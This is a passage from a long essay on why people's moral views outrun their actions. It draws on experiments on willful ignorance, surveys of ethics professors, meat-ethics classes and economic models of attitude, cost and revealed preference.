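Cost explains why the average precinct opposed the tax, but not why some precincts opposed it much more than others. Political ideology, measured from votes on other initiatives, accounted for about 90 percent of those differences. A conservative who distrusts the state government with her money could want a stable climate and still vote no. A poll by Climate Solutions, *November election did not temper voters' taste for climate action*, partly supports this. Among people who favored climate action but had not voted for the 2018 measure,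 71 percent wanted the state to move to entirely clean electricity. However, Climate Solutions campaigns for such policies, and respondents may not have considered that clean electricity can raise bills too.

### Would people pay if others did?

A *conditional cooperator* pays her share of a public good if she expects enough other people to pay theirs. Suppose a village of 100 households wants a flood wall, and 69 of them would contribute if they expected at least half the village to. Each of the 69 guesses that only 43 households are willing, so nobody contributes, and everyone takes this as proof that the neighbors don't care. If they all learned the true number, the 69 households would pay and be glad they had.

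This is a *coordination failure*, in which people do worse than they could because each misjudges what the others will do. The villagers don't need to worry more about floods to solve it. A free rider is a different problem, because he would keep his money even if the other 99 households paid. Telling him how generous his neighbors are won't help, and might reassure him that the wall will be built without him.

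In Andre and colleagues' global survey, 69 percent of people said they would give 1 percent of their income, but the average guess was that 43 out of 100 others in their country would. People underestimated the number in all 125 countries. Those who guessed higher were also more willing to give, by 0.46 percentage points for each additional point in their guess. If the guess causes the willingness, correcting the 26-point error would raise willingness by about 12 points.

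But the causation could run the other way. People often judge others by themselves, so someone who is willing to give will guess that others are too. The pessimists also may not be very wrong, since the survey compared their guesses with what their neighbors said rather than with what their neighbors would pay. Someone who knows that people exaggerate their generosity might hear that 69 percent say they are willing and reasonably expect 43 percent to pay.

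An experiment with real donations points toward free riding. In *The Cost of Climate Action* (2024), people decided how much of a sum to donate to climate activism, and on average they gave about half. When they learned that a large, organized group was already fighting climate change, they became less concerned about the need to contribute. This need not be selfish, because for someone who cares only about the total a cause receives, every dollar from others makes their own less necessary. News that others are giving can therefore persuade some people to join in and others that they can stop. The effect may depend on whether people hear that their neighbors are giving a fair share or that professionals are handling the problem.

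Washington's voters twice rejected a carbon tax, but they may still have been willing to act if others did. A state tax means that nobody in the state has to go first, but it doesn't bind anyone elsewhere, and most of the emissions that warm Washington come from elsewhere. Its voters would have been in much the same position as Dana at the meat counter, paying for their own small part with no assurance that others would do the same. Most Californians voted for cage-free eggs, but that ban gave them most of what they were voting for. The carbon tax was also about ten times as expensive per person as the egg ban.

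On this evidence, I don't think the climate gap is mainly a coordination failure. Coordination probably explains much of why people do so little alone, and some of why they vote against local taxes. But if 69 percent of people felt strongly enough to give up 1 percent of their income, I would expect more than half of the participants in Mannheim to have spent some of their €40 gift. Most people seem to have a real but fairly weak concern, which a modest cost or doubt that others will do their part can outweigh.

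### Meat, charity and climate compared

| | Meat | Charity | Climate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is harmed | Farm animals | People who are poor or ill, usually strangers | People everywhere, including future generations |
| The person's part in it | Pays for the harm | Does not prevent it | Causes a very small share of it |
| Whether one person's act matters | Probably, for a few animals | Yes, for whoever the gift reaches | A little, for a very large number of people |
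| Main personal cost | Pleasure, habit and social ease | Money | Money and some effort |

The gap in charity is the hardest to excuse by pointing to what others do, because a hospital can use a donor's $25 whether or not her neighbors give. But the donor did not make anyone ill, and there is no obvious point at which she has given enough. Someone who believes that the poor should be helped could fall short of that belief whether she gives 1 percent of her income or 20. We therefore can't measure the gap without deciding how much giving the belief requires, which people rarely specify.

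One person's emissions do make a difference to the climate. Anderson and colleagues cite estimates that a ton of carbon dioxide does between $11 and $105 of damage. A person who avoids emitting a ton prevents roughly that much harm, but almost none of the benefit goes to her. One person's choice to stop buying chicken also matters, even though losing one customer has no noticeable effect on a farm. If a thousand people stop buying it, farmers will raise fewer birds, and each of the thousand is responsible for part of the reduction.

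In the future, technology could remove some of these sacrifices more easily than others. Electricity from a wind turbine runs a refrigerator as well as electricity from coal, so people will use it once it is cheap and reliable, even if they care no more about the climate than they do today. Meat is harder to replace, because a substitute has to match the taste, and some people would still object to it as unnatural. Charity has no such substitute, because giving money away always leaves the giver with less of it.

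## Does the gap show weak values or high costs?

People may fail to act on a concern because it is weak or because acting on it is hard, and their behavior looks the same either way. In 1963 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed considering both together, much as we do when we judge ability from a test. A student who can add but can't integrate hasn't contradicted herself, and the two results show roughly how much math she knows. Campbell thought attitudes worked the same way. Telling a pollster that factory farming is wrong is easy, paying more for chicken is harder, and giving up meat is harder still. On this view, someone who condemns factory farms but buys the cheap chicken cares enough to take the easiest step but not the harder ones.

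Campbell had in mind a strict scale on which anyone who does a hard act must also do all the easier ones, as Kaiser and Wilson (2019) explain in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*. Inconsistency would mean doing the hard act but not the easier one, such as giving up meat for the animals' sake while telling pollsters that factory farms are fine, which is the reverse of Dana's conduct. LaPiere's hotel owners weren't inconsistent in this sense either, since they refused Chinese guests only by letter, which was easier than refusing them in person.

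### A formula for easy and hard acts

Real people are less orderly than this, and a committed vegetarian may forget to sign a petition. Florian Kaiser, Katarzyna Byrka and Terry Hartig (2010) therefore replaced Campbell's strict rule with probabilities. They used the Rasch model, which researchers also use to score ability tests:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = θ − δ

Here p is the chance that a person acts, θ (theta) is the strength of her attitude, and δ (delta) is the difficulty of the act, which includes money, time, effort and social disapproval. The left side is the logarithm of the odds that she acts. When θ equals δ, the log odds are zero and she has a 50 percent chance of acting.

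Suppose Dana's attitude is θ = 1. For an act of difficulty 3, the right side is −2, so the odds are about 0.135 to 1 and she acts about 12 percent of the time. For an act of difficulty −1, the right side is 2 and she acts about 88 percent of the time. If condemning factory farms has a difficulty of −1 and buying the better chicken has a difficulty of 3, she condemns factory farms at a rate 76 percentage points higher than she buys the better chicken, even though her attitude is the same in both cases.

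Now add a neighbor who cares less, with θ = −1:

| Difficulty of the act (δ) | Dana (θ = 1) | Neighbor (θ = −1) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 12% | 2% | 10 points |
| 1 | 50% | 12% | 38 points |
| −1 | 88% | 50% | 38 points |
| −3 | 98% | 88% | 10 points |

From top to bottom, the table shows what the formula predicts if abundance makes an act easier. Dana and her neighbor both go from rarely buying the better chicken to almost always buying it, even though the neighbor cares no more about chickens at the bottom of the table than at the top. If acting well became easy enough, nearly everyone would do it, and their behavior would reveal very little about their values.

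One objection is that the account is circular, because if we infer Dana's attitude from what she buys, we can't then use it to explain what she buys. Campbell himself saw this problem. Kaiser and Wilson reply that researchers can measure the attitude with one set of acts, including answers to questions, and use it to predict a different set. They tried this with a survey of 2,257 Americans from the 1984 presidential election, using 44 judgments and feelings about Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale to predict how people voted. Guessing that everyone voted for Reagan would have been right for 58 percent of the voters in the sample, while predictions based on their attitudes were right for about 88 percent.

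That answers the charge of circularity, but it is a rather easy test. Voting for a candidate you like takes no more time, money or effort than voting for one you don't, and the votes were self-reported. Kaiser, Kibbe and Hentschke (2021), in *Offsetting behavioral costs with personal attitude*, propose that the attitude-behavior gap might arise partly because researchers ignore these demands. We can't learn much about that from an election in which both choices are equally easy.

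Separating the measurements also leaves a problem unsolved, because the formula uses only the difference between θ and δ. If we add 2 to everyone's attitude and 2 to the difficulty of every act, all the predictions stay the same. The formula therefore can't distinguish a population with strong values facing high costs from one with weak values facing low costs. It can show that Dana cares more than her neighbor, or that giving up meat is harder than signing a petition. To find out whether people in general care a lot, we have to change a cost whose size we know and see what they do.

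### Which costs would money remove?

The difficulty of an act is the sum of several parts, and abundance would reduce some of them much more than others. Suppose buying the better chicken and giving up meat both have a difficulty of 3 for Dana. Buying the better chicken is hard mainly because of its price, which accounts for 2.5 of the 3. Giving up meat is hard mainly because she likes it, has always cooked it and would have to explain herself to her family, so money accounts for only 0.5. If money no longer mattered, the chance that she bought the better chicken would rise from 12 to 62 percent, while the chance that she gave up meat would rise from 12 to only 18 percent.

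So we can't predict what abundance would do just from how rarely people act well today. The two acts looked equally hard until the price disappeared. A cheap substitute with the same taste would remove more of the difficulty than a large inheritance, unless her family thought it was disgusting.

The formula also assumes that an act is equally difficult for everyone. Kaiser and Wilson say researchers must check this assumption each time, and it seems doubtful for food. A meatless dinner is easy for someone who grew up eating lentils. If she eats one every night and Dana doesn't, the formula will give her a higher attitude score, when she may only have different habits.

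### What happens when kindness gets cheaper?

James Andreoni and John Miller (2002) directly varied the price of giving. Participants repeatedly divided tokens between themselves and a stranger. The tokens were worth different amounts to each person, so giving the stranger a dollar cost the participant between 33 cents and $3. Nearly everyone chose consistently enough for an economist to treat generosity as something they bought, like any other good.

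But a lower price affected people differently. Nearly half of the participants came closest to keeping everything, whatever giving cost. About three in ten came closest to equalizing the two payoffs, so they gave a smaller share of their tokens when each one was worth more to the stranger. The rest came closest to maximizing the total payoff, giving a lot when it was cheap and keeping the tokens when it wasn't. Only this last group roughly fits the popular idea that people become more generous when giving costs less.

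The sociologists Andreas Diekmann and Peter Preisendörfer proposed the *low-cost hypothesis*, which holds that environmental concern influences behavior mainly where acting takes little money or effort. A concerned household may sort its glass and paper but keep its car. If the hypothesis is right, surveys showing that environmentalists recycle more are poor evidence of what environmentalists would sacrifice.

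The hypothesis and the formula agree that neither Dana nor her neighbor will often do hard acts. They differ about very easy acts, because in the formula the difference between Dana and her neighbor shrinks again once an act is so easy that the neighbor does it too. *The Attitude-Behavior Relationship* (Kaiser and Schultz, 2009) describes the question as controversial, with some models implying that attitudes matter more as acts get harder and others that they matter less. Which is right may not matter much for a forecast about abundance, since both allow many more people to act well when doing so gets easier.

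All of this evidence could also reflect a desire to look generous, since someone who cares only about her reputation will give more when giving costs less. To find out whether people care about the result of their giving, an experiment has to keep the cost of giving the same and make it easier to avoid looking selfish.

### Moral wiggle room

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) gave participants a simple choice. Option A paid the participant $6 and a stranger $1, while option B paid each of them $5. When participants could see all the payoffs, 74 percent chose B, giving up a dollar so that the stranger would get four more.

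In another version, participants knew they would earn $6 from A and $5 from B, but not what the stranger would earn. The stranger's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as before or reversed, and if they were reversed, A was better for both people. Participants could find out for free by clicking a button. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 44 percent didn't click. Among participants whose interests actually conflicted with the stranger's, the share choosing B fell to 37 percent.

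Clicking a button might have seemed like a nuisance, or people might have felt less responsible for failing to click than for doing something. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a comment that borrowed the original title, removed these differences by using paper folders. Participants had to open either a folder that revealed the stranger's payoffs or one that didn't. The researchers also arranged the payments so that even they couldn't tell who had chosen what. These are the results where interests conflicted:

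| Share choosing the fair option | Dana, Weber and Kuang | Larson and Capra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone knew the payoffs | 74% | 78% |
| Payoffs hidden, all participants | 37% | 22% |
| Payoffs hidden, those who looked | 75% | 40% |
| Payoffs hidden, those who didn't look | 0% | 0% |

Larson and Capra had only 54 participants, half of whom made no decision that affected anyone's pay, so their percentages are very rough. But the drop is large in both experiments.

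Someone who doesn't look isn't being unkind by choosing A and taking the extra dollar, because the stranger gets $3 on average from either option. The decision not to look is the questionable one. If she looks and chooses whichever option is better for the stranger, she gives up 50 cents on average and the stranger gains $2. Helping was therefore no more expensive than in the first version, where giving up $1 gained the stranger $4, yet half as many people did it.

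On Campbell's scale, θ − δ fell from about 1.0 to −0.5. Cost explains the whole drop only if noticing and clicking a button added about 1.6 to the difficulty of being fair. Otherwise, some of what looked like a strong attitude in the first version depended on participants having no excuse.

Dana, Weber and Kuang also tested shared responsibility. In a version described in Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), two people, Alice and Bob, decide what a third person, Cindy, receives, and Cindy does badly only if both choose selfishly. People were much more likely to choose selfishly in this version than when deciding alone. Alice's choice is less likely to affect Cindy, but being kind also costs Alice less on average, because she loses the dollar only when Bob is selfish too. Feddersen and colleagues found nearly the opposite in elections, where people gave more weight to the moral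 option as a single vote mattered less. Perhaps voting lets people take a moral stand, while sharing a decision mostly lets Alice rely on Bob to be kind.

### How much of it is concern for appearances?

These results suggest that many people who choose the fair option want to avoid being knowingly unfair more than they want the stranger to have $5. In Larson and Capra's experiment, nobody else could have thought badly of a particular participant, so participants may have been concerned with how they saw themselves. Lower costs might therefore not reveal widespread kindness, because even if everyone were rich, people could still choose not to learn how their decisions affect others.

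Other researchers have repeated the experiment many times. In *Ignorance by choice*, the first meta-analysis of willful ignorance, Vu, Soraperra and colleagues combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. They found that 40 percent of people avoided the information, and that altruistic choices fell by 15.6 percentage points when people could avoid it. That drop is substantial, but less than half of the 37 points in the original experiment.

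The strongest reply is that many people who don't look aren't protecting their image. Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tested this by having some participants make the same choice for two strangers. These participants earned nothing extra from either option, so they had no selfishness to hide. If people avoid information only to excuse selfishness, all of them should have looked. In the first of four studies, 55 percent didn't look, compared with 67 percent of those whose own money was at stake. Across the studies, Exley and Kessler attribute at most 19 to 34 percent of the avoidance to image concerns. If those shares also apply to the original experiment, at most 8 to 15 percent of its participants stayed ignorant to protect their image.

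Laziness, inattention and confusion probably explain much of the rest. In another of their experiments, participants earned 50 cents whichever option they chose, so helping the other person was free. When the payoffs were visible, more than 90 percent chose the option that helped. When seeing the payoffs took a click, 47 percent of participants in one study didn't click. But when participants first had to say whether they wanted to see the payoffs, only 25 percent declined.

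This makes people look less hypocritical, though not especially caring. Most would rather help a stranger than not, but for many of them the preference is too weak to make them find out how. A parent choosing for her child would have clicked. Still, many more people looked when they were asked a direct question, which cost them nothing. Attention seems to be one of the main things that acting well requires, and even rich people have a limited amount of it.

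But inattention can't be the whole explanation. Grossman and Hua cite experiments in which some people stayed ignorant even when ignorance cost them money. They also report that when ignorance is the default but no longer excuses a selfish choice, people readily click to get the information. Someone who was merely lazy would stay ignorant whether or not it gave them an excuse. Exley and Kessler studied only why people avoid information. Some people who looked and then chose the fair option may also have done so to think well of themselves, and the method doesn't count them.

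The share of people who avoid the information varies with the situation, so none of these percentages is a fixed share of people who only pretend to care. In 14 studies that Grossman and Hua compared, between 16 and 73 percent of participants stayed ignorant. More people avoided the information under time pressure, and fewer did when it was cheaper to get or when being fair cost less. In one study, asking participants what they believed about others greatly reduced ignorance, and nobody yet understands why. Experiments with Norwegians and some experiments with donations found no effect. A few people avoid learning what kindness will cost them so that they won't be tempted to change their minds.

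Concern for one's self-image is still some evidence of values, as it was for the people who looked away from the hogs. Someone who wants to think of herself as fair might well support a rule requiring everyone to look at the payoffs.

Whether people care about others or about their own image matters most when the harm is out of sight. If Dana cares about the chickens, she'll want to know whether the label on the better chicken is true. If she cares mainly about not being a person who knowingly buys cruelty, a picture of a red barn may satisfy her, whatever the chicken costs. The canteen diners who avoided evidence about farming responded strongly when they saw it, which suggests that some people are in between. They can care once they know about the harm, but someone has to show them, and having more money wouldn't change that.

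## Does moral reflection change behavior?

If considered judgments guide conduct, ethics professors, who think about right and wrong for a living, should behave differently from professors in other fields. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011) reports a survey of 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments at universities in five American states. The professors rated various acts on a scale from "very morally bad" to "very morally good", then answered questions about their own conduct. The questions about meat covered only mammals, because some people see a moral difference between mammals and other animals.

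| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Called regularly eating mammals bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate mammal meat at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Called giving 10% of income to charity good | 89% | 85% | 73% |
| Average share of income given, among those who gave | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Called regularly donating blood good | 84% | 80% | 72% |
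| Donated blood in 2008 or 2009, if eligible | 13% | 14% | 10% |
| Called it bad to have no organ-donor symbol on one's license | 60% | 56% | 42% |
| Had the symbol | 68% | 65% | 69% |

The ethicists had stricter views on all four subjects, but they did not clearly behave better on any of them. On other subjects, the groups hardly differed in their views or behavior. More than 80 percent of each group thought it was bad not to answer students' emails consistently, and members of each group answered, on average, just under two of the three emails researchers sent while posing as students. All three groups voted about equally often, according to state records.

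The gap between the ethicists' views and conduct was widest on charity. Only 9 percent said that the typical professor had no duty to give anything, compared with about a quarter of the other professors. Yet ethicists gave about the same share of their income as professors outside philosophy. The researchers promised half of the people invited to take the survey a $10 donation to a charity of their choice if they completed it. The response rate among ethicists was 59 percent with or without the promise.

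Ministers and priests might not be surprised by this, because Schwitzgebel writes in a 2015 Aeon essay that no member of the clergy has ever claimed in conversation with him that clergy behave better on average than laypeople.

The result for meat is weaker evidence against moral reflection than it looks, though. Among ethicists who called eating mammals bad, 27 percent had eaten one at their last evening meal, compared with 52 percent of the other ethicists. The split among professors outside philosophy was similar, at 23 and 51 percent. If the ethicists had eaten like the outside professors who shared their views, about 34 percent would have eaten mammal meat that evening. The actual figure was 37 percent, against 45 percent for the outside professors. That 8-point difference was not statistically significant, but it is most of the 11 points expected from the ethicists' stricter views.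 Ethicists were also about twice as likely as the outside professors to say they ate no mammals (27 versus 13 percent).

We can't tell from a survey whether the views changed the diets. Someone who gave up meat at twenty may have gone into ethics because of it, or may have come to condemn meat afterwards. The voting results suggest that some ethicists do fit their opinions to their habits. They voted no more often than anyone else, but how highly they rated voting correlated with how often they voted (.36, compared with .01 for professors outside philosophy).

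Schwitzgebel and Rust consider several other explanations. Reflection may have no effect on conduct, or it may improve some people and give others better excuses. Ethicists may have started out worse than average and become average through reasoning. They may think no more than other people about how to live, if they spend their working hours on abstract questions. But the survey found no sign that specialists in practical issues behaved better than specialists in theory.

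Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner (2019) repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better than their colleagues on the vast majority of issues. Meat was the exception, since ethicists condemned eating it more and reported eating less of it. But reported meat-eating differed much more between the American and European samples than between ethicists and their colleagues. Part of the difference between the samples may be due to the ten years between the surveys, during which many academics seem to have cut down on meat.

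### Teaching students about meat

An experiment can test the effect of reflection more directly, by having some people think about an issue and others not. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, by Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, reports an experiment on whether students who study the ethics of meat buy less of it. The three philosophers disagreed in advance about the result. Singer, whose book *Animal Liberation* has turned many readers vegetarian, and Cokelet predicted that the students would buy substantially less meat. Schwitzgebel, with the ethics professors in mind, expected no detectable change.

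Researchers divided 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read an essay by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that enjoying the taste of meat does not justify the suffering on factory farms. The students then discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a short video at home. The other group did the same with an essay on giving to charity. The researchers obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students.

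As Singer and Cokelet predicted, students who discussed the ethics of eating meat went on to buy it less often. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be full meals, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 percent for these students and stayed at 52 percent for those who discussed charity. The effect seems to have lasted at least several weeks. But all the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians, so students may have been responding to them rather than to the argument.

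The follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), therefore used mostly teaching assistants who ate meat. Only 113 of the 730 participating students had usable purchase records, and these were compared with the records of 226 students from outside the classes. Meat purchases fell about as much under meat-eating teachers as under vegetarian ones. They fell from 30 to 21 percent in classes that watched a film with footage of factory farms, and from 30 to 25 percent in classes that only read and talked, a drop that was just barely statistically significant.

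At Occidental College, also in California, Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Bustamante gave economics students a talk about meat's effects on the climate and on health. Other students heard about economic inequality. The three experiments compare as follows:

| | Students with records | Meat share of purchases before | After | Comparison group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Riverside, first experiment | 495 | 28% | 25% | No change |
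| Riverside, follow-up | 339 | 30% | 23% | 31%, then 30% |
| Occidental | 215 | 58% | 54% | 65–67% throughout |

Reports of how long the change lasts are hard to reconcile. Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that the Occidental students slowly returned to roughly their old rate by the end of the first year. The pandemic kept them from tracking their own students for that long. But Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante kept collecting the Occidental students' purchase data, and in 2023 they reported that students who had heard the talk were choosing meat 5.6 percentage points less often, with no sign of reversal over three years. The three-year result uses more data, but it comes from one small college, and the talk gave health reasons as well as moral ones.

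The change in what students bought after one class doesn't really conflict with the finding that a career in ethics had so little effect on the professors. The classes moved purchases by only 3 to 7 points, and a survey with about 200 people in each group could easily miss a difference that small.

### Why purchases change less than intentions

The classes changed opinions more than diets. In the follow-up, the share of students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 percent. The share who said they would give it up for at least a month, or eat it no more than once a week, rose from 27 to 34 percent. Few if any became strict vegetarians. Students who said they would avoid factory-farmed meat bought meat in 32 percent of their larger purchases, compared with 47 percent for the other students.

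Reviews of the wider research find the same pattern. *Harnessing Moral Psychology to Reduce Meat Consumption* (May and Kumar, 2022) cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Maya Mathur and colleagues, which found that appeals to animal welfare change people's attitudes to meat. But most of the studies in it measured only stated attitudes or intentions. In 2025 Seth Ariel Green, Benny Smith and Mathur pooled 41 studies that measured what people ate or bought at least a day later. Across about 87,000 participants, the average effect was 0.07 standard deviations. If people eat meat at an average of ten meals a week, with a standard deviation of five, that is about one fewer meal with meat every three weeks. The overall drop in the first Riverside experiment was roughly the same size.

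Campaigns aimed only at red and processed meat had a larger effect, at 0.25 standard deviations. Some of the people they reached may have switched to chicken, though, which would mean more animals on factory farms, because a chicken provides much less meat than a cow.

Intentions probably change more than behavior partly because saying that you will eat less meat is easy, and the person asking has often just explained why you should. People are also usually asked while the argument is fresh, but they buy food over weeks in which they get hungry, eat with friends and forget. And each purchase depends on many other things, such as what the canteen is serving that day.

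People also misjudge their own conduct. In the professors' survey, 122 people said they answered every email from students and had received all three of the researchers' test emails. Only 31 percent had answered all three. Some may have ignored names they didn't recognize, but others must have believed they were more conscientious than they were. Self-reports used to measure the effect of an ethics class will reflect such mistaken beliefs along with any real change.

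Campus receipts don't record what students eat elsewhere, and a student who stops buying chicken on campus may eat it at home instead. The true effect of the classes could therefore be even smaller than the recorded one.

### Aiming to be about as good as everyone else

Schwitzgebel explains the behavior of ethicists, and of most other people, with what he calls *moral mediocrity*. He thinks people generally aim to be about as good as their peers, rather than good by an absolute standard.

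Suppose Dana reads Rachels and concludes that she shouldn't eat factory-farmed chicken at all. She eats it five times a week, and so do her friends. If Schwitzgebel is right, she cares more about how she compares with them than about meeting the standard she has just accepted. She might cut down to four times a week and feel quite good about it, because she would then be doing a little better than her friends. Similarly, an ethicist might be convinced that she ought to give away a tenth of her income but give little more than before, because her colleagues haven't become more generous.

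This would explain why the ethicists had stricter views than other professors but behaved much the same. Something similar may have happened in the Riverside classrooms. At the end of the follow-up discussions, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Overall, 39 percent did, but the share ranged from 5 percent in one class to 79 percent in another. One teaching assistant reported that a student had stood up and announced a pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

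However, people in the same group would behave alike even if they never compared themselves with one another, because they tend to face the same prices and eat in the same canteens. Not everyone aims for the average either, since more than a quarter of the American ethicists ate no mammals. To test the theory, researchers have to change what people believe about their peers without changing how difficult or expensive it is to act well.

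If Schwitzgebel is right, a shift in norms would change far more behavior than a good argument would. If Dana's friends went from five chicken dinners a week to two, she would probably go down to about two as well, without having read anything new. So would people who had never thought about chickens. But she would also go up to seven if her friends ate more. At Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona, visitors stole eight times as much wood when a sign said that many past visitors had taken some as when a sign asked them not to.

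Moral mediocrity also implies that a society's conduct could settle at very different levels while its considered moral judgments stayed the same. If nearly everyone thinks factory farming is wrong but still buys from factory farms, each person is as good as the rest and has little reason to change. If nearly everyone stopped, the few who carried on would feel that they were behaving worse than their peers.

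### Why reasons work better in company

May and Kumar also think other people's behavior matters, but for a different reason. They think many meat eaters are not convinced they should eat less meat. They attribute this partly to motivated excuse-making and partly to what the psychologist Robert Cialdini calls *social proof*, treating what others do as evidence of what is right. Dana may find nothing wrong with Rachels's argument, but her parents, doctor and minister have presumably heard something like it, and they all eat chicken. She could reasonably suspect the argument has a flaw she hasn't spotted.

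An argument becomes more persuasive as more people act on it, because each person who does removes some of the evidence against it. Rachels suspected that people rarely respond to ethical appeals unless they see others responding. People also pay more attention to members of their own group, and to those they trust or admire, than to strangers.

May and Kumar's account probably fits the general public better than it fits ethicists. Most of the ethicists in the American survey said that eating mammals was bad, so many of those who ate them accepted the conclusion without acting on it. But 81 percent of professors outside philosophy did not call it bad, and many of them may eat meat because they doubt the argument.

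Social proof on its own can spread bad habits as easily as good ones, so May and Kumar think lasting progress also needs reasons. Their example is the decline of hostility to gay people. Many people discovered that a friend or relative was gay, and their affection gave them a motive to think the matter through. They reasoned that if a gay brother didn't deserve to be shunned, neither did gay strangers. As more people changed their minds, it became easier for others to do so.

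The experiments May and Kumar cite are encouraging, although it isn't always clear that social proof explains the results. At a Stanford University cafe, more than 300 customers read that 30 percent of Americans try to eat less meat. When the text described this as a recent change, 34 percent ordered a meatless lunch, compared with 17 percent when it didn't. That is a surprisingly large effect for a few words, and I would expect a smaller one elsewhere. At three Danish conferences, fewer than 10 percent of guests chose a vegetarian lunch when the default was meat, and almost 90 percent had one when the default was vegetarian. May and Kumar suggest that the default told guests what was normal. But many guests may have kept the default only because they didn't care enough about lunch to tick a box.

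### Reflection when acting well costs less

In nearly all of this research, acting well still required a sacrifice. The professors and students who decided that eating meat was wrong had to give up food they liked, and the donors had to give up money. None of the studies followed people who had thought a question through and could then act on their conclusion without giving anything up.

In a Dutch experiment, asking people about their values apparently changed what many of them ordered. At a zoo restaurant where vegetarian and meat burgers cost the same, researchers put up posters asking customers whether they considered animal welfare important. Faunalytics' *Leveraging Cognitive Dissonance To Reduce Meat Consumption* reports that this nearly doubled the vegetarian share of the 1,883 burgers sold during the study. Posters saying only that the vegetarian burger was animal-friendly and cost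 the same did not have this effect. However, zoo visitors may be unusually fond of animals, and the study didn't test the posters with a more expensive vegetarian burger.

The formula that treats behavior as the result of attitude and difficulty suggests why reflection might matter more in such cases. Suppose that giving up meat has a difficulty of 5 for Dana, and that a month of reading raises her attitude from 1 to 2. Her chance of giving it up rises from about 2 to 5 percent, an increase that a study would probably miss. If good substitutes had cut the difficulty to 1, the same month of reading would raise her chance from 50 to 73 percent.

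The least demanding act in the professors' survey neither supports this idea nor counts much against it. Getting an organ-donor symbol takes almost no effort, and ethicists were 18 percentage points more likely than professors outside philosophy to say that it was bad not to have one, but no more likely to have one. However, among the professors outside philosophy, those who held that view were only 21 points more likely than the rest to have the symbol. The ethicists' stricter views should therefore have raised their rate by about 4 points, which is too small a difference for a survey of this size to detect.

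## Do a person's values lie in choices or in considered judgments?

The students who discussed factory farming changed their opinions more than they changed what they ate for lunch. Whether they came to value animals more, or only to say that they did, depends on what it means to value something. Economists have mostly judged people's values by what they choose, while many philosophers judge them by what people would endorse after careful thought.

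### The case for choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a way to study consumers without guessing what went on in their heads. If Dana buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, she reveals that she prefers A. The theory requires only that her choices be consistent, so she should never buy B when she could afford A.

Choices are good evidence partly because people have to give something up to make them, so they can't exaggerate as they do about hypothetical payments. Choices also show how much someone cares. If Dana will pay $1 extra for higher-welfare chicken but not $3, we know roughly what it is worth to her. We couldn't learn that from her telling a pollster that factory farming is wrong.

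Relying on choices also makes it harder for other people to speak for Dana, because they can't so easily disagree about what is on her receipts. If her real values are whatever she would endorse after reflection, anyone can claim to know the result. A vegetarian will probably think she would give up meat, and a chicken farmer will think she would stop worrying.

### One ranking with too many jobs

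The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected in *Rational Fools* (1977) that economists expect a single ranking to describe what a person chooses, what is good for her and what she thinks she ought to do. He distinguished two motives that can make these differ. A person acts from *sympathy* when someone else's suffering makes her feel worse, so that helping also makes her feel better. She acts from *commitment* when she thinks something is wrong and is ready to act against it even if she gains nothing. A person may buy cage-free eggs out of sympathy, because the thought of caged hens makes her feel sick, or out of commitment, because she thinks cages are wrong even though she feels nothing in particular.

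Dana could therefore have several rankings of the same three dinners:

| What the ranking represents | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Her comfort, if she doesn't think about the birds | Cheap chicken | Better chicken | Lentils |
| Her comfort, if she does think about them | Better chicken | Cheap chicken | Lentils |
| What she thinks is right | Lentils | Better chicken | Cheap chicken |

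If Dana buys the cheap chicken, we learn which ranking she acted on that evening, but she still has the other two. Sen proposed that people also have *metarankings*, or rankings of their rankings. For example, Dana might wish she acted on what she thinks is right. Sen's examples include wishing one liked vegetarian food more or enjoyed smoking less. A single ranking of dinners can't represent such a wish.

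An economist could reply that one ranking can describe choices made from commitment by putting the committed choice at the top. That is true, but doing so makes the ranking less informative. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, describes a soldier whose captain orders him to plant a flag on a hill. We can represent the soldier as maximizing something when he climbs the hill, since almost any pattern of behavior fits some such description. But he cares about following orders, not about flags on hills, and we can't learn that just from where he planted the flag.

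Sen's distinction also separates what a person values from what is good for her. If Dana buys the better chicken out of duty and enjoys it no more than the cheap one, she has acted on her values but left herself somewhat worse off. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019) distinguishes two senses of wanting something, being disposed to try to get it and being genuinely attracted to it. Dana might want the better chicken only in the first sense.

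### Choices depend on beliefs

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, argues that choices reveal preferences only if we know what the chooser believes. Romeo kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead. His suicide does not show that he preferred death to a life with her, even though that life was available to him.

Most shopping mistakes are less dramatic, but they cause the same problem. Suppose Dana would pay up to v dollars to avoid buying a chicken that lived badly, and thinks there is a probability q that the cheap one did. If the better chicken costs d dollars more and she trusts its label, she buys the cheap one whenever

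q × v < d

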